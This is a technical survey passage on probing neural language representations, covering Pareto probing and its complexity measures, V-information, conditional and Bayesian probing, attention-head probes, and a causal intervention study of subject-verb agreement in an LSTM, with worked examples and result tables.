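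Hewitt and Manning limited the complexity of a linear probe and found that BERT's vectors beat ELMo's at every limit. To make their case against simplicity, Pimentel and colleagues added one-hot vectors to a similar comparison. The one-hot vectors did best when the probe had to be very simple, because a word's identity is the most useful single fact for tagging, a one-hot vector supplies it directly, and a very simple probe can't use much else. A researcher who valued only simplicity would have to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more syntax than BERT's vectors do.

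### The frontier and its area

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such probes.

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.70 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.85 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.80 | no, B is simpler and more accurate |
| D | 0.8 | 0.90 | yes |

The Pareto hypervolume summarizes the frontier as a single number, the area under the staircase formed by plotting the accuracy of the best probe within each complexity limit. Probe A is the best available from 0.1 to 0.3, B from 0.3 to 0.8, and D from 0.8 to 1, so the area is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.745. According to *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022), Zitzler and Thiele first proposed this measure, which is now the most common way to judge how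 well a set of solutions approximates a Pareto frontier.

Hypervolume can hide differences in accuracy at particular complexity limits. Suppose a second representation has two probes, one with complexity 0.05 and accuracy 0.78 and the other with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.82. Its hypervolume is 0.757, slightly more than the first representation's, although the first gives better accuracy at every complexity limit from 0.3 upwards. The ranking also depends on the maximum complexity on the scale. If the maximum were 2 instead of 1, the hypervolumes, divided by 2 to keep them comparable, would be 0.82 for the first representation and 0.79 for the second, reversing their order.

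Pimentel and colleagues had to choose a maximum complexity to compute hypervolumes, because one of their complexity measures has no upper limit. For tagging, they set it at 400. They also advise against reporting hypervolumes without the Pareto curves.

### Four measures of complexity

Two of the measures apply to linear probes, and both depend on the singular values of the weight matrix W. These are the factors by which W stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions.

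- The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. A probe of rank r reduces each vector to r numbers and computes the scores for all the tags from those. To enforce a limit, the researcher writes W as the product of two thinner matrices.
- The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The researcher adds λ times this sum to the training loss, and a larger λ gives a smaller norm. The nuclear norm is the closest convex approximation to the rank, which makes it easier to optimise.

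The rank can't exceed the number of labels, so it gives few distinct levels of complexity for a small tagset, while the nuclear norm varies continuously. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a cap on rank rules some functions out, whereas a penalty on the norm only makes training less likely to reach them.

The other two measures work for any type of probe, because they test how much it can memorise.

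- In the label-shuffled measure, the researcher shuffles the labels among the words of the training set and trains the probe on them. Its complexity is its accuracy on that same training set.
- In the fully shuffled measure, the researcher also shuffles the words themselves, so that a network such as BERT computes its vectors from scrambled text. The probe then can't exploit the structure of real sentences to memorise the labels. This makes no difference to type-level vectors, which don't depend on the order of the words.

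Shuffling the labels resembles a control task, but a control task gives every occurrence of "blind" the same random label, while shuffling can make it a noun in one sentence and a determiner in the next. Memorisation of shuffled labels can therefore be measured only on the training set, whereas Hewitt and Liang could test for memorisation on new sentences. Their selectivity measure subtracts control accuracy from accuracy on the real task, while Pareto probing plots the two accuracies against each other.

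The shuffled measures need no prior over weights and no change to the training procedure. But they describe what a type of probe could memorise, not what a particular probe learned, so a large MLP that learns a nearly linear rule for the real tags still counts as complex. The measures also depend on the representation. A large MLP counts as less complex on fastText than on BERT, because fastText gives every occurrence of "the" the same vector. No probe can then memorise different labels for different occurrences.

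### The matrix normal claim

Pimentel and colleagues turn the nuclear norm penalty into a prior over the weights to connect the norm with Voita and Titov's description length. The prior's density is proportional to exp(−(λ/2)‖W‖∗²), where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm. They write that this prior is mathematically equivalent to a matrix normal distribution. With their settings, the weights in that distribution are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/λ.

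The two are not equivalent. The exponent of the matrix normal contains tr(WᵀW), the sum of the squared weights. This is the square of a different norm, the Frobenius norm, and it equals Σσᵢ², where the σᵢ are the singular values. The square of the nuclear norm is

(Σσᵢ)² = Σσᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} σᵢσⱼ.

The squared nuclear norm adds cross terms to the sum of squared singular values, and these vanish only if at most one singular value is non-zero. For example, one matrix might have singular values 5 and 0, and another 3 and 4. The sum of squares is 25 for both, so the matrix normal gives them the same density. The squared nuclear norm is 25 for the first and 49 for the second, so the proposed prior gives a much higher density to the first, which has lower rank. A matrix normal prior of this kind amounts to ordinary weight decay, which does not favor low rank.

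A smaller mismatch is that the training loss contains the nuclear norm rather than its square, so the matching prior is proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖∗). Neither mistake affects the experiments, because Pimentel and colleagues trained their probes with the nuclear-norm penalty.

### Tagging and dependency labels

Pimentel and colleagues used treebanks in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They probed multilingual BERT, fastText and the two baselines from the April paper: fixed random vectors, one per word, and "one-hot" vectors, which are trained along with the probe. For English they also probed ALBERT and RoBERTa, two later relatives of BERT. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes, half with a penalty on the nuclear norm and half with a limit on rank. They also trained 50 MLPs with zero to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units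 (with zero layers, the probe is linear), and repeated the training on shuffled data to measure complexity.

The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tagging.

| Complexity measure | Vectors | English | Turkish | Basque | Finnish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | BERT | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| | fastText | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| | one-hot | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
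| | random | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Rank | BERT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | fastText | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | one-hot | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | random | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled labels | BERT | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| | fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | one-hot | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
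| | random | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

With the nuclear norm as the complexity measure, Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors dominate BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at any level of complexity. This can't be true of one-hot vectors alone, because their hypervolume is lower than BERT's in all three languages. The claim is presumably about the two together, with one-hot vectors ahead at small norms and fastText at larger ones. In English, one-hot vectors are best for simple probes and ALBERT for complex ones.

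The one-hot result also seems to depend heavily on the complexity measure. The word vectors are trained along with the probe, so they can store information about each word's tag, and the nuclear norm of W doesn't count any of it. Training could make the word vectors ten times longer and the weights ten times smaller, cutting the norm to a tenth without changing any prediction. The random vectors identify each word just as well but stay fixed, and their hypervolume in Basque is 0.58, against 0.84 for one-hot vectors. When complexity is measured with shuffled labels, which does count memorising in the word vectors, one-hot vectors score below random ones in four languages and level with them in English.

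On tagging, BERT beats fastText in two languages by the nuclear norm, in four by rank, and in two by shuffled labels, with a tie in Finnish. The same model leads under all three measures only in English (BERT) and Turkish (fastText).

Pimentel and colleagues argue that type-level vectors look nearly as good as contextual ones mainly because the tasks are easy. When they measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels, probes that could memorise little were as accurate as those that could memorise a lot. Giving each word its most common tag in the training set gets 86% of tags right in English and between 72% and 87% in the other languages. A similar lookup for dependency labels is right 58% to 68% of the time. It uses the pair of words, then the dependent word alone if the pair is new, then the head.

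### Full dependency parsing

They also propose a harder task, predicting the head of every word in the sentence, which yields the whole dependency tree. Their parser passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word as a possible head and one for the word as a dependent. It scores every pair with a learned weight matrix and turns the scores into probabilities over the possible heads. They took the design from an existing parser and removed its recurrent network, so all information about context has to come from the representation. Accuracy is the share of words with the correct head. For the complexity measure, they shuffle the heads within each sentence.

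| Vectors | English | Turkish | Basque | Finnish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| random | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| one-hot | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In English, BERT's hypervolume lead over fastText grows from 0.04 on tagging to 0.11 on dependency labels and 0.17 on parsing. ALBERT scores 0.57 on English parsing, and RoBERTa scores 0.54. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual representations encode much more syntax than type-level ones and that researchers need hard tasks to see the difference.

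Marathi is the exception, perhaps because its treebank has only about 3,000 training words. With so few shuffled labels to memorise, even modest probes may count as complex. The tagging results fit this explanation, since BERT beats fastText in Marathi by rank and nuclear norm and loses only when complexity is measured by memorisation. The difference between 0.25 and 0.27 could also be noise, given so little data.

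The parsing task is less new than the paper suggests, since Hewitt and Liang's edge prediction task also involved predicting each word's head. The main differences are the parser's design and the range of probes. A harder task doesn't remove the problem with the complexity measure. When Pimentel and colleagues repeated the parsing experiment with linear probes and the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again did best with the simplest probes.

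### What the frontier leaves open

If one representation's curve lies above another's everywhere, the comparison doesn't depend on how complex a probe the researcher allows. If the curves cross, they show where the ranking changes, which a single probe can't do. In both cases, the researcher has to choose a complexity measure for the horizontal axis, and the frontier offers no way to check that choice. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evaluation of a probe's complexity "a very open problem". They ask researchers to state whether a measure describes a whole family of probes or one trained probe, and whether it concerns what the probe could represent or what training tends to find.

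Some complexity measures can be ruled out. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two language models that give identical outputs for every input. It proves that, under standard assumptions, the final-layer vectors of one are an invertible affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) of the other's. For every probe on the first model, a family of probes should therefore contain one that gives the same scores on the second. Otherwise a property could look accessible in one model and inaccessible in the other, although both represent the same information.

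A limit on rank passes this test, because an invertible change of coordinates doesn't alter the rank of W. A limit on the nuclear norm fails it, because if one model's vectors are ten times as long as the other's, the same predictions need only a tenth of the norm. This also affects comparisons between BERT and fastText, unless the researcher first brings the two models' vectors to a common scale.

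Lee and Kondor also prove that, among families of probes that form a finite-dimensional linear space, the only admissible ones are the polynomials up to some degree, apart from the trivial family containing only zero. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree-one case. On a task that required relating two words, a simple degree-two probe beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC. The theorem about equivalent models covers only the last layer. The result about admissible families does not determine which degree to use, so the question of how complex a probe should be remains in a narrower form.

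### What later work took up

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) kept the trade-off between accuracy and complexity but measured complexity as the number of bits needed to send the probe's parameters. Its probe was a subset of BERT's own weights, found by search, that performs the task when the others are set to zero. This subnetwork scored higher than an MLP added to BERT on tagging (93.4 against 90.3), dependency parsing (86.9 against 76.7) and recognising names (87.9 against 84.8). It was also more accurate at every level of complexity. On tagging and parsing it was still accurate with 72 bits, one for each of 72 weight matrices, while the MLP got much worse at around 20,000 bits.

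The 72 bits don't include the classification layer on top, which Cao and colleagues also train. The subnetwork probe is therefore more complex than 72 bits, but the MLP probe has the same layer, so the order of the two doesn't change. Cao and colleagues also write that the subnetwork is worse at learning tasks from random networks. This is clear only for names, where the subnetwork scored 30.8 on a fully randomised BERT and the MLP scored 53.3. On tagging, the subnetwork scored slightly higher than the MLP on random networks. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises a related difficulty with methods that read a parse tree off a network's attention weights without any training. These methods belong at the low end of the complexity axis, but one could also count the complexity of the parsing algorithm.

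In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) also compared families of probes, an idea they adopted from Pareto probing, but they did not use the Pareto frontier. They scored a representation by the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a family of probes assigns to the observed labels, averaged over all possible probe weights. A family that is too simple can't fit the labels, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other possible labellings, so both score low. For each representation, they kept the best score among linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers.

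Immer and colleagues object that Pareto probing depends on the choice of a complexity measure and say that their method doesn't. But their method averages over weights, which requires choosing a prior, as description length did. They reduce the influence of this choice by fitting the prior's strength to the data. In their experiments, fastText did better than BERT on every word-level task in Turkish, which agrees with the tagging hypervolumes under all three measures. They suspect that fastText benefits from building word vectors from pieces of words, since Turkish adds many endings to its words. For dependency labels, BERT was better in all six languages. Immer and colleagues reject the call for harder tasks because they see probing as a search for the best model at the lowest possible complexity, whether the task is simple or not.

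Pimentel and Cotterell themselves kept the harder task but stopped comparing a range of probes. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) predicted whole syntax trees with a single probe built exactly like one of BERT's attention heads. The network's design sets the limit on the probe's complexity, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one.

Probe-Ably, a toolkit presented in *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), trains probes over a range of complexities and plots the results. It still measures complexity by the nuclear norm for linear probes, and uses the number of parameters for MLPs. *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022) used the toolkit to train 50 probes of varying complexity.

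Recent studies of large language models mostly use a linear probe and perhaps one larger probe as a check. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, a comparison with random representations and, where useful, description length. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probed models for the type of opponent they faced in repeated games and also computed a codelength. As the inference required more steps, accuracy fell in the same way for a linear probe and an MLP with two hidden layers. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), MLPs were more accurate than linear probes on both LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Qwen stayed ahead and its accuracy still peaked at layer 20. Such checks can show whether the ranking of representations changes between the two probes, but not whether it changes among probes simpler than the linear one, where one-hot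 vectors overtook BERT.

These properties depend on much more than the identity of one word, so the tasks have become harder, though the 2020 paper may not be the reason. Simple baselines can still do well on some of them. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compared probes on a multilingual model with baselines such as TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. The probes and baselines predicted seven measures of a question's complexity, such as the depth of its syntax tree. TF-IDF methods had the highest selectivity on four of the seven, but the model's vectors gave the lowest error on tree depth and on the combined score.

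## Usable information for a limited reader

Pareto probing leaves the researcher to decide how to measure a probe's complexity. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead argue that how much information a message holds about a subject depends on what its reader can compute. For example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to everyone else.

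### Defining the reader

Xu and colleagues describe a reader by a predictive family V. This is a set of functions, each of which takes an input x and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. V must also allow a reader to answer without any input, written ∅. If some function in V can return a distribution P, then V must contain a function that returns P for every input and for ∅. They call this condition optional ignorance. A linear probe meets it, because setting its weights to zero leaves only the constants. The definitions are then

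H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)],

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The infimum is the lowest value that members of the family reach or approach. The conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y | X), is therefore the cross-entropy that the best probe in the family would have with unlimited data. The V-information is the number of bits that probe saves over the best guess without the input.

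If V contains every possible function, its best member is the true p(y | x), so V-information equals mutual information. The April 2020 proposal to treat probing as estimating mutual information therefore assumes a reader with no limits. If the reader instead predicts a number with a linear function and Gaussian noise of fixed variance, V-information is R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of Y, up to a constant factor that depends on the units.

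V-information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. In their 2022 paper on attention heads, Pimentel and colleagues say that it can't exceed the mutual information, but this holds only if the family can express how often each label occurs. Suppose Y is a fair coin, X is a copy of it, and the reader can only answer "99% heads" or "99% tails". Without X, either answer has an average log loss of 3.33 bits. With X, the loss is 0.01 bits, so the V-information is 3.3 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit. Softmax probes with a constant for each label avoid this problem.

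### Two bits and their XOR

Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The bits determine the label, so the mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit.

A linear reader computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The inputs 00 and 11, which have label 0, get the scores c and c + w₁ + w₂. The inputs 10 and 01, which have label 1, get c + w₁ and c + w₂. Both pairs have the average score c + (w₁ + w₂)/2. The loss on an input is a convex function of its score, so giving both inputs in a pair their average score never increases the pair's total loss. The reader then makes the same prediction for all four inputs. Since the two labels are equally likely, the best constant prediction is ½, which has a loss of 1 bit. H_V(Y |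 X) and H_V(Y) are therefore both 1 bit, and the V-information is zero.

Accuracy can make a reader seem to gain information from the representation when it does not. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1, the reader predicts 1 unless both bits are 0, which is right for three of the four inputs. But its cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, which is worse than that of a reader who ignores the representation.

Suppose the next layer computes h = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). Then h is the XOR of a and b, equal to 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear reader with the score 10h − 5 has a loss of 0.01 bits, and scaling up the score brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

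| Representation | Mutual information with the label | Linear reader | Reader with a small hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| h, the XOR of a and b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The layer raised the linear reader's usable information without breaking the data-processing inequality, because the inequality concerns mutual information, which was 1 bit both before and after the layer. Xu and colleagues say that V-information violates the inequality, meaning that a layer can increase I_V. This can't happen if the reader can run the layer itself. More exactly, if for every function f in V, V also contains the function that applies the layer t and then f, then I_V(t(X) → Y) can't exceed I_V(X → Y). A linear layer therefore never helps a linear reader, but a non-linear layer can. This explains how Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve at higher layers of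 an image network even though the layers added no information.

Othello-GPT seems to be a real case of the XOR problem. It is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from game records. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's vectors. When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", the linear probes were right 74% of the time and the MLP probes 89%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, the linear probes reached 99%. A disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If the vectors hold those two facts separately, a linear probe can read each but not the colour.

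### Three parts of a probe's loss

The average loss of a trained probe is the sum of three parts. The first is H(Y | X), the uncertainty that no reader could remove. The second is the extra loss from the limits of the probe's family, which *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the V-entropy gap. The third is the amount by which the trained probe falls short of the best one in its family. For the linear reader of a and b, the V-entropy gap is 1 bit.

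The second and third parts are both errors when estimating mutual information, and a bigger probe reduces them, but only the third is an error when estimating V-information. Choosing the probe with the lowest cross-entropy is still sound advice within one probe family, but moving from linear probes to MLPs changes the quantity being measured.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimates from N examples. The bound holds with high probability and typically shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. It grows with the family's Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the family can fit random noise. Pareto probing measures something similar by shuffling labels. On Xu and colleagues' account, a complex family is legitimate but needs more data for a reliable estimate.

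### What a layer adds to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that subtracting a baseline probe's score, as the April 2020 paper did to estimate the gain, can understate what a layer contributes. Suppose the word alone gives a linear reader 3 bits about a tag and the context adds 0.4. A representation that encodes only the contextual part would have an estimated gain of 0.4 − 3 = −2.6 bits, although it supplies the 0.4 bits that the baseline lacks.

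Their remedy is to give both probes the baseline B. One probe gets B followed by zeros, and the other gets B followed by the layer's vector R. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional V-information,

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R),

which is 0.4 bits in the example. The second probe can always set its weights on R to zero, so the true value can't be negative. The estimated gains in the April 2020 paper had no such protection, because the probe on BERT's vectors didn't also receive the word-level vector. In theory it could recover the word from BERT's vector, but a limited reader may fail to.

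Hewitt and colleagues tested linear probes on ELMo and on the base version of RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers. The baseline for each network was its own word-level layer. The table gives their results, in bits, for ELMo's two contextual layers.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
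| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, layer 1's lead over layer 2 falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 once both probes have the word-level vector. This suggests that part of the original gap arose because word identity is harder to read from layer 2, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, subtraction makes part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers, but conditional probing shows that the part-of-speech information missing from the word-level layer lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning makes the layers' results more alike for dependency labels and changes nothing for named entities or sentiment.

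The two columns can also be used to check the estimates. For each layer, the conditional value minus the subtracted one equals H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R), which is the usable information the word-level vector adds to the layer. For the 17 tags, it is 0.02 bits at layer 1 and 0.04 at layer 2. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate for sentiment at layer 1 is −0.01, so differences of a hundredth of a bit may be noise or rounding. Sentiment estimates are probably the noisiest because each sentence has only one label, but the ELMo result for part of speech also depends on a few hundredths of a bit, so the trend over RoBERTa's 12 layers is better evidence.

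Other researchers have used the conditional form outside probing. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) used it in *Data Checklist* to look for shortcuts in datasets, and found that a list of offensive words gave a small language model 0.563 bits about whether a tweet was hateful or offensive, while the whole tweet gave 0.649. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how much a description of a person adds to predictions of that person's ratings, given the item.

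Garg objects that a conditional gain is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Garg tested a transformer that combined the results of several simulated studies of one effect. Each study had a known sampling variance, and the studies also differed from each other by a hidden amount that the network had to infer. The probe predicted the total precision of the studies, on a log scale, and the baseline used the sampling variances. On new data where sampling variance dominated, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 in R². The most that a linear reader could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network's vectors supplied 95% of the available gain in both cases.

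Garg concludes that the data lost information and the representation did not degrade. This seems right for the probed quantity. But the error of the network's own predictions was within 3% of the ideal estimator's on the original data and 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's on the new data, so some aspect of the network's performance got worse.

Garg also used spelling and wording alone to compute baselines for published results. For places around the world, a small decoder predicted the coordinates from letter sequences in the name with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.91 for a probe on Llama-2-70B. For places in New York City, the figures were 0.33 and 0.36. For the age of a user in synthetic conversations, the wording gave 98% accuracy, the same as the best published probe. By the data-processing inequality, the text has at least as much mutual information with these properties as the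 network's vectors do, so the comparison makes sense only in terms of usable information, that is, what a small decoder can learn from letters and what a linear probe can learn from the network.

### A reader with beliefs and finite data

V-information assumes that the reader has already found the best function in V. Like mutual information, it ignores how many examples that takes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, by Pimentel and Cotterell, instead describes a reader by a family of distributions, a prior over its parameters and a dataset d. After seeing d, the reader holds updated beliefs p_θ. The Bayesian mutual information is the difference between two cross-entropies:

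I_θ(R → T | d) = E[−log₂ p_θ(t | d)] − E[−log₂ p_θ(t | r, d)].

The averages use the true distribution, so a reader's confidence in a false belief does not count as information. In the paper's example, the reader expects two unrelated variables to match. Suppose each variable has two equally likely values, and the reader, told the value of one, assigns probability 2/3 to the other having the same value. The reader's loss then rises from 1 bit to 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

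Under Bayesian mutual information, the theorem that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence no longer holds in general. If the reader's family includes the true distribution, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information as the data grow without limit (under standard conditions on the prior), and the theorem holds in the limit. If the family doesn't include the true distribution, the limit is V-information, and a network's vectors can be more informative than the raw sentence. With finite data, the vectors can be more informative in either case, because processing can reduce how much the reader has to learn. Two contextual networks can also differ in how informative their vectors are, and probing can measure that difference.

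Pimentel and Cotterell ran 50 experiments per task, with training sets that ranged from one example to a whole treebank. Each probe was either linear or an MLP with at most two hidden layers. They started every probe with nearly uniform predictions over the labels, so that it began with no information. In dependency labelling with very little data, vectors from BERT and similar models had negative information, meaning that probes using them did worse than a baseline that only counted how often each label occurred. fastText's vectors were useful even then. With all the English data, ALBERT's vectors were the most informative.

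They attributed the negative values to overfitting, since the vectors have many dimensions and the prior was weak. Their approximation may also have contributed. A true Bayesian reader averages its predictions over all plausible weights, but they trained a single probe with weight decay. Such a probe tends to be overconfident when trained on only a few examples.

They also disputed the claim in *Pareto Probing* that tagging is too easy a task. Tagging is hard for a reader with few examples, and their curves separate the representations in that range. They preferred Bayesian mutual information to codelength because it converges as the data grow, while codelength grows without limit. This is a small advantage, since codelength per label also converges. Both quantities describe the same learning process. Online codelength adds up the reader's losses while it learns, and Bayesian mutual information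 compares its loss at one point with that of a reader who has no representation.

### Whether the dispute has only moved

One objection is that V-information leaves the choice of V to the researcher, which reopens the argument over simple or complex probes. The definition doesn't pick a family, and the XOR table gives a correct answer for each one. Pimentel and Cotterell call a restriction to linear readers arbitrary, but their own reader also needs a family, as well as a prior. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending a V. They say the choice should rest on reasons from outside the theory, and they treat it as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property.

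I_V changes what counts as a disagreement between probing results. Hewitt and Liang's MLPs found more of ELMo's dependency edges than their bilinear probe did. At least one of these results is wrong if both are estimates of "the information in the representation", but both can be right if each is reported with its V. The claim that "ELMo encodes syntax" is therefore incomplete without a V.

Usable information doesn't resolve Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorisation. An MLP that learns an arbitrary tag for every word has still extracted usable information, because a function in V can predict the tags from the vectors. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and say they aren't concerned with how many examples the probe needs. A researcher who is concerned with that needs codelength, Bayesian mutual information or a control task.

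In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that having to choose V, the set of functions a reader can use, is "a crucial design freedom". They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks by how well a function in V could reconstruct one layer's vectors from the other's. Measured similarity increased for every pair as they expanded V from rotations to rotations with rescaling, and then to all affine maps. Two layers can therefore look different to a reader limited to rotations but similar to one that can use any affine map.

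According to Lee and Kondor's theorem, two language models that give identical outputs can have last layers that differ by any invertible affine map. A reader limited to rotations could judge such models different, which is a good reason not to use one to compare the last layers of language models. Almudévar and Ortega experimented only on vision models, so their results don't test this case.

The choice of V is easier when the question specifies the reader. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used over six million Etsy product listings to study how much a listing's text reveals about an AI agent's decision to select or pass over the product. GPT-5-mini made the decisions, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict them with and without the text. After ChatGPT's release, the information the fine-tuned model could use rose by 0.143 bits, over 40%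 of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change. The listings may have become more informative for machines alone, although the fine-tuned model is only a stand-in for the agents that shop on Etsy.

### A probe built like an attention head

Each component of a neural network is also a reader of the vectors that earlier layers produce. On this basis, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2022 that a probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract should have exactly the same architecture as that component. They called this the architectural bottleneck principle. It justifies linear probes for the vectors that enter a network's final layer, because that layer is a linear map with a softmax, but it gives no reason to prefer linear probes elsewhere.

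They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that can compare the vectors of different words. Their probe computes the probability of a dependency tree in three steps:

1. For each pair of words, it multiplies one word's vector by a matrix K and the other's by a matrix Q, and takes the dot product as a score.
2. For each word, a softmax turns the scores into weights over all the words in the sentence, as in an ordinary head.
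3. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its edges, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees. A result from graph theory, the matrix-tree theorem, makes it possible to compute this sum without listing the trees.

The family V contains every distribution that some choice of the matrices K and Q can produce. Pimentel and colleagues trained K and Q from random starting values on annotated sentences in English, Basque, Tamil and Turkish. They also used a deep neural network to estimate the mutual information between a sentence and its tree, which came to 31.2 bits for English. The table gives the best layer of each model.

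| Model | Best layer | Usable by an attention head | Share of the 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

An untrained transformer gave much lower values, so the probe's attention-head form alone doesn't make the trees readable. A more restricted probe, with K equal to Q as in some earlier work on syntax, recovered at most 23 bits in English. The shares may be somewhat too high, because the 31.2 bits come from a trained network, and a better one might have found more.

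Under the principle, researchers choose a model component instead of a complexity level. That choice is easier to defend, but it still affects the answer. For example, if a layer holds the two bits a and b, a linear output layer can't read their XOR, while a hidden layer inside the next transformer block can. Researchers could also treat all the remaining layers as one component, which would be a much more powerful reader than a single attention head. The third step of the probe, which turns weights into a distribution over trees, isn't part of any attention head.

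The family also includes heads that the network doesn't have. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the probe's trained weights with those from BERT's own heads, none of the heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. They allowed that several heads might produce one together, and concluded only that BERT could use syntax when it computes attention.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) studies signs in a language model's vectors that a text was part of the training data. At each layer, it compares a linear probe for the target token with the model's own unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Both readers are linear, but the probe is trained on labelled data, while the unembedding comes from the model and needs no further training. The paper calls what the probe recovers "decodable" and what the unembedding recovers "used".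 The word "used" fits the last layer best, because the model doesn't apply its unembedding at middle layers. A low score there may only mean that later layers have yet to put the information into a form the unembedding can read.

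## Causal use as the test of encoding

Pimentel and colleagues' probe could extract syntax trees from BERT's vectors, but none of BERT's attention heads produced those trees. Several researchers had already argued that to find out whether a network relies on a property, one has to change that property in the network's vectors and see whether its output changes.

### Pushing a network towards the right verb

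English verbs agree with their subjects, so a language model has to keep track of whether the subject was singular or plural until the verb arrives. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied how an LSTM with two layers does this. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's activations at each word. On the memory cells of the second layer, the probes were right 91% of the time in sentences where the network preferred the correct verb form, and 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. In the second group the information was often already corrupt at the subject, so Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there:

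1. They ran the network up to the subject and stopped it.
2. They applied the probes to the hidden activations and memory cells of both layers.
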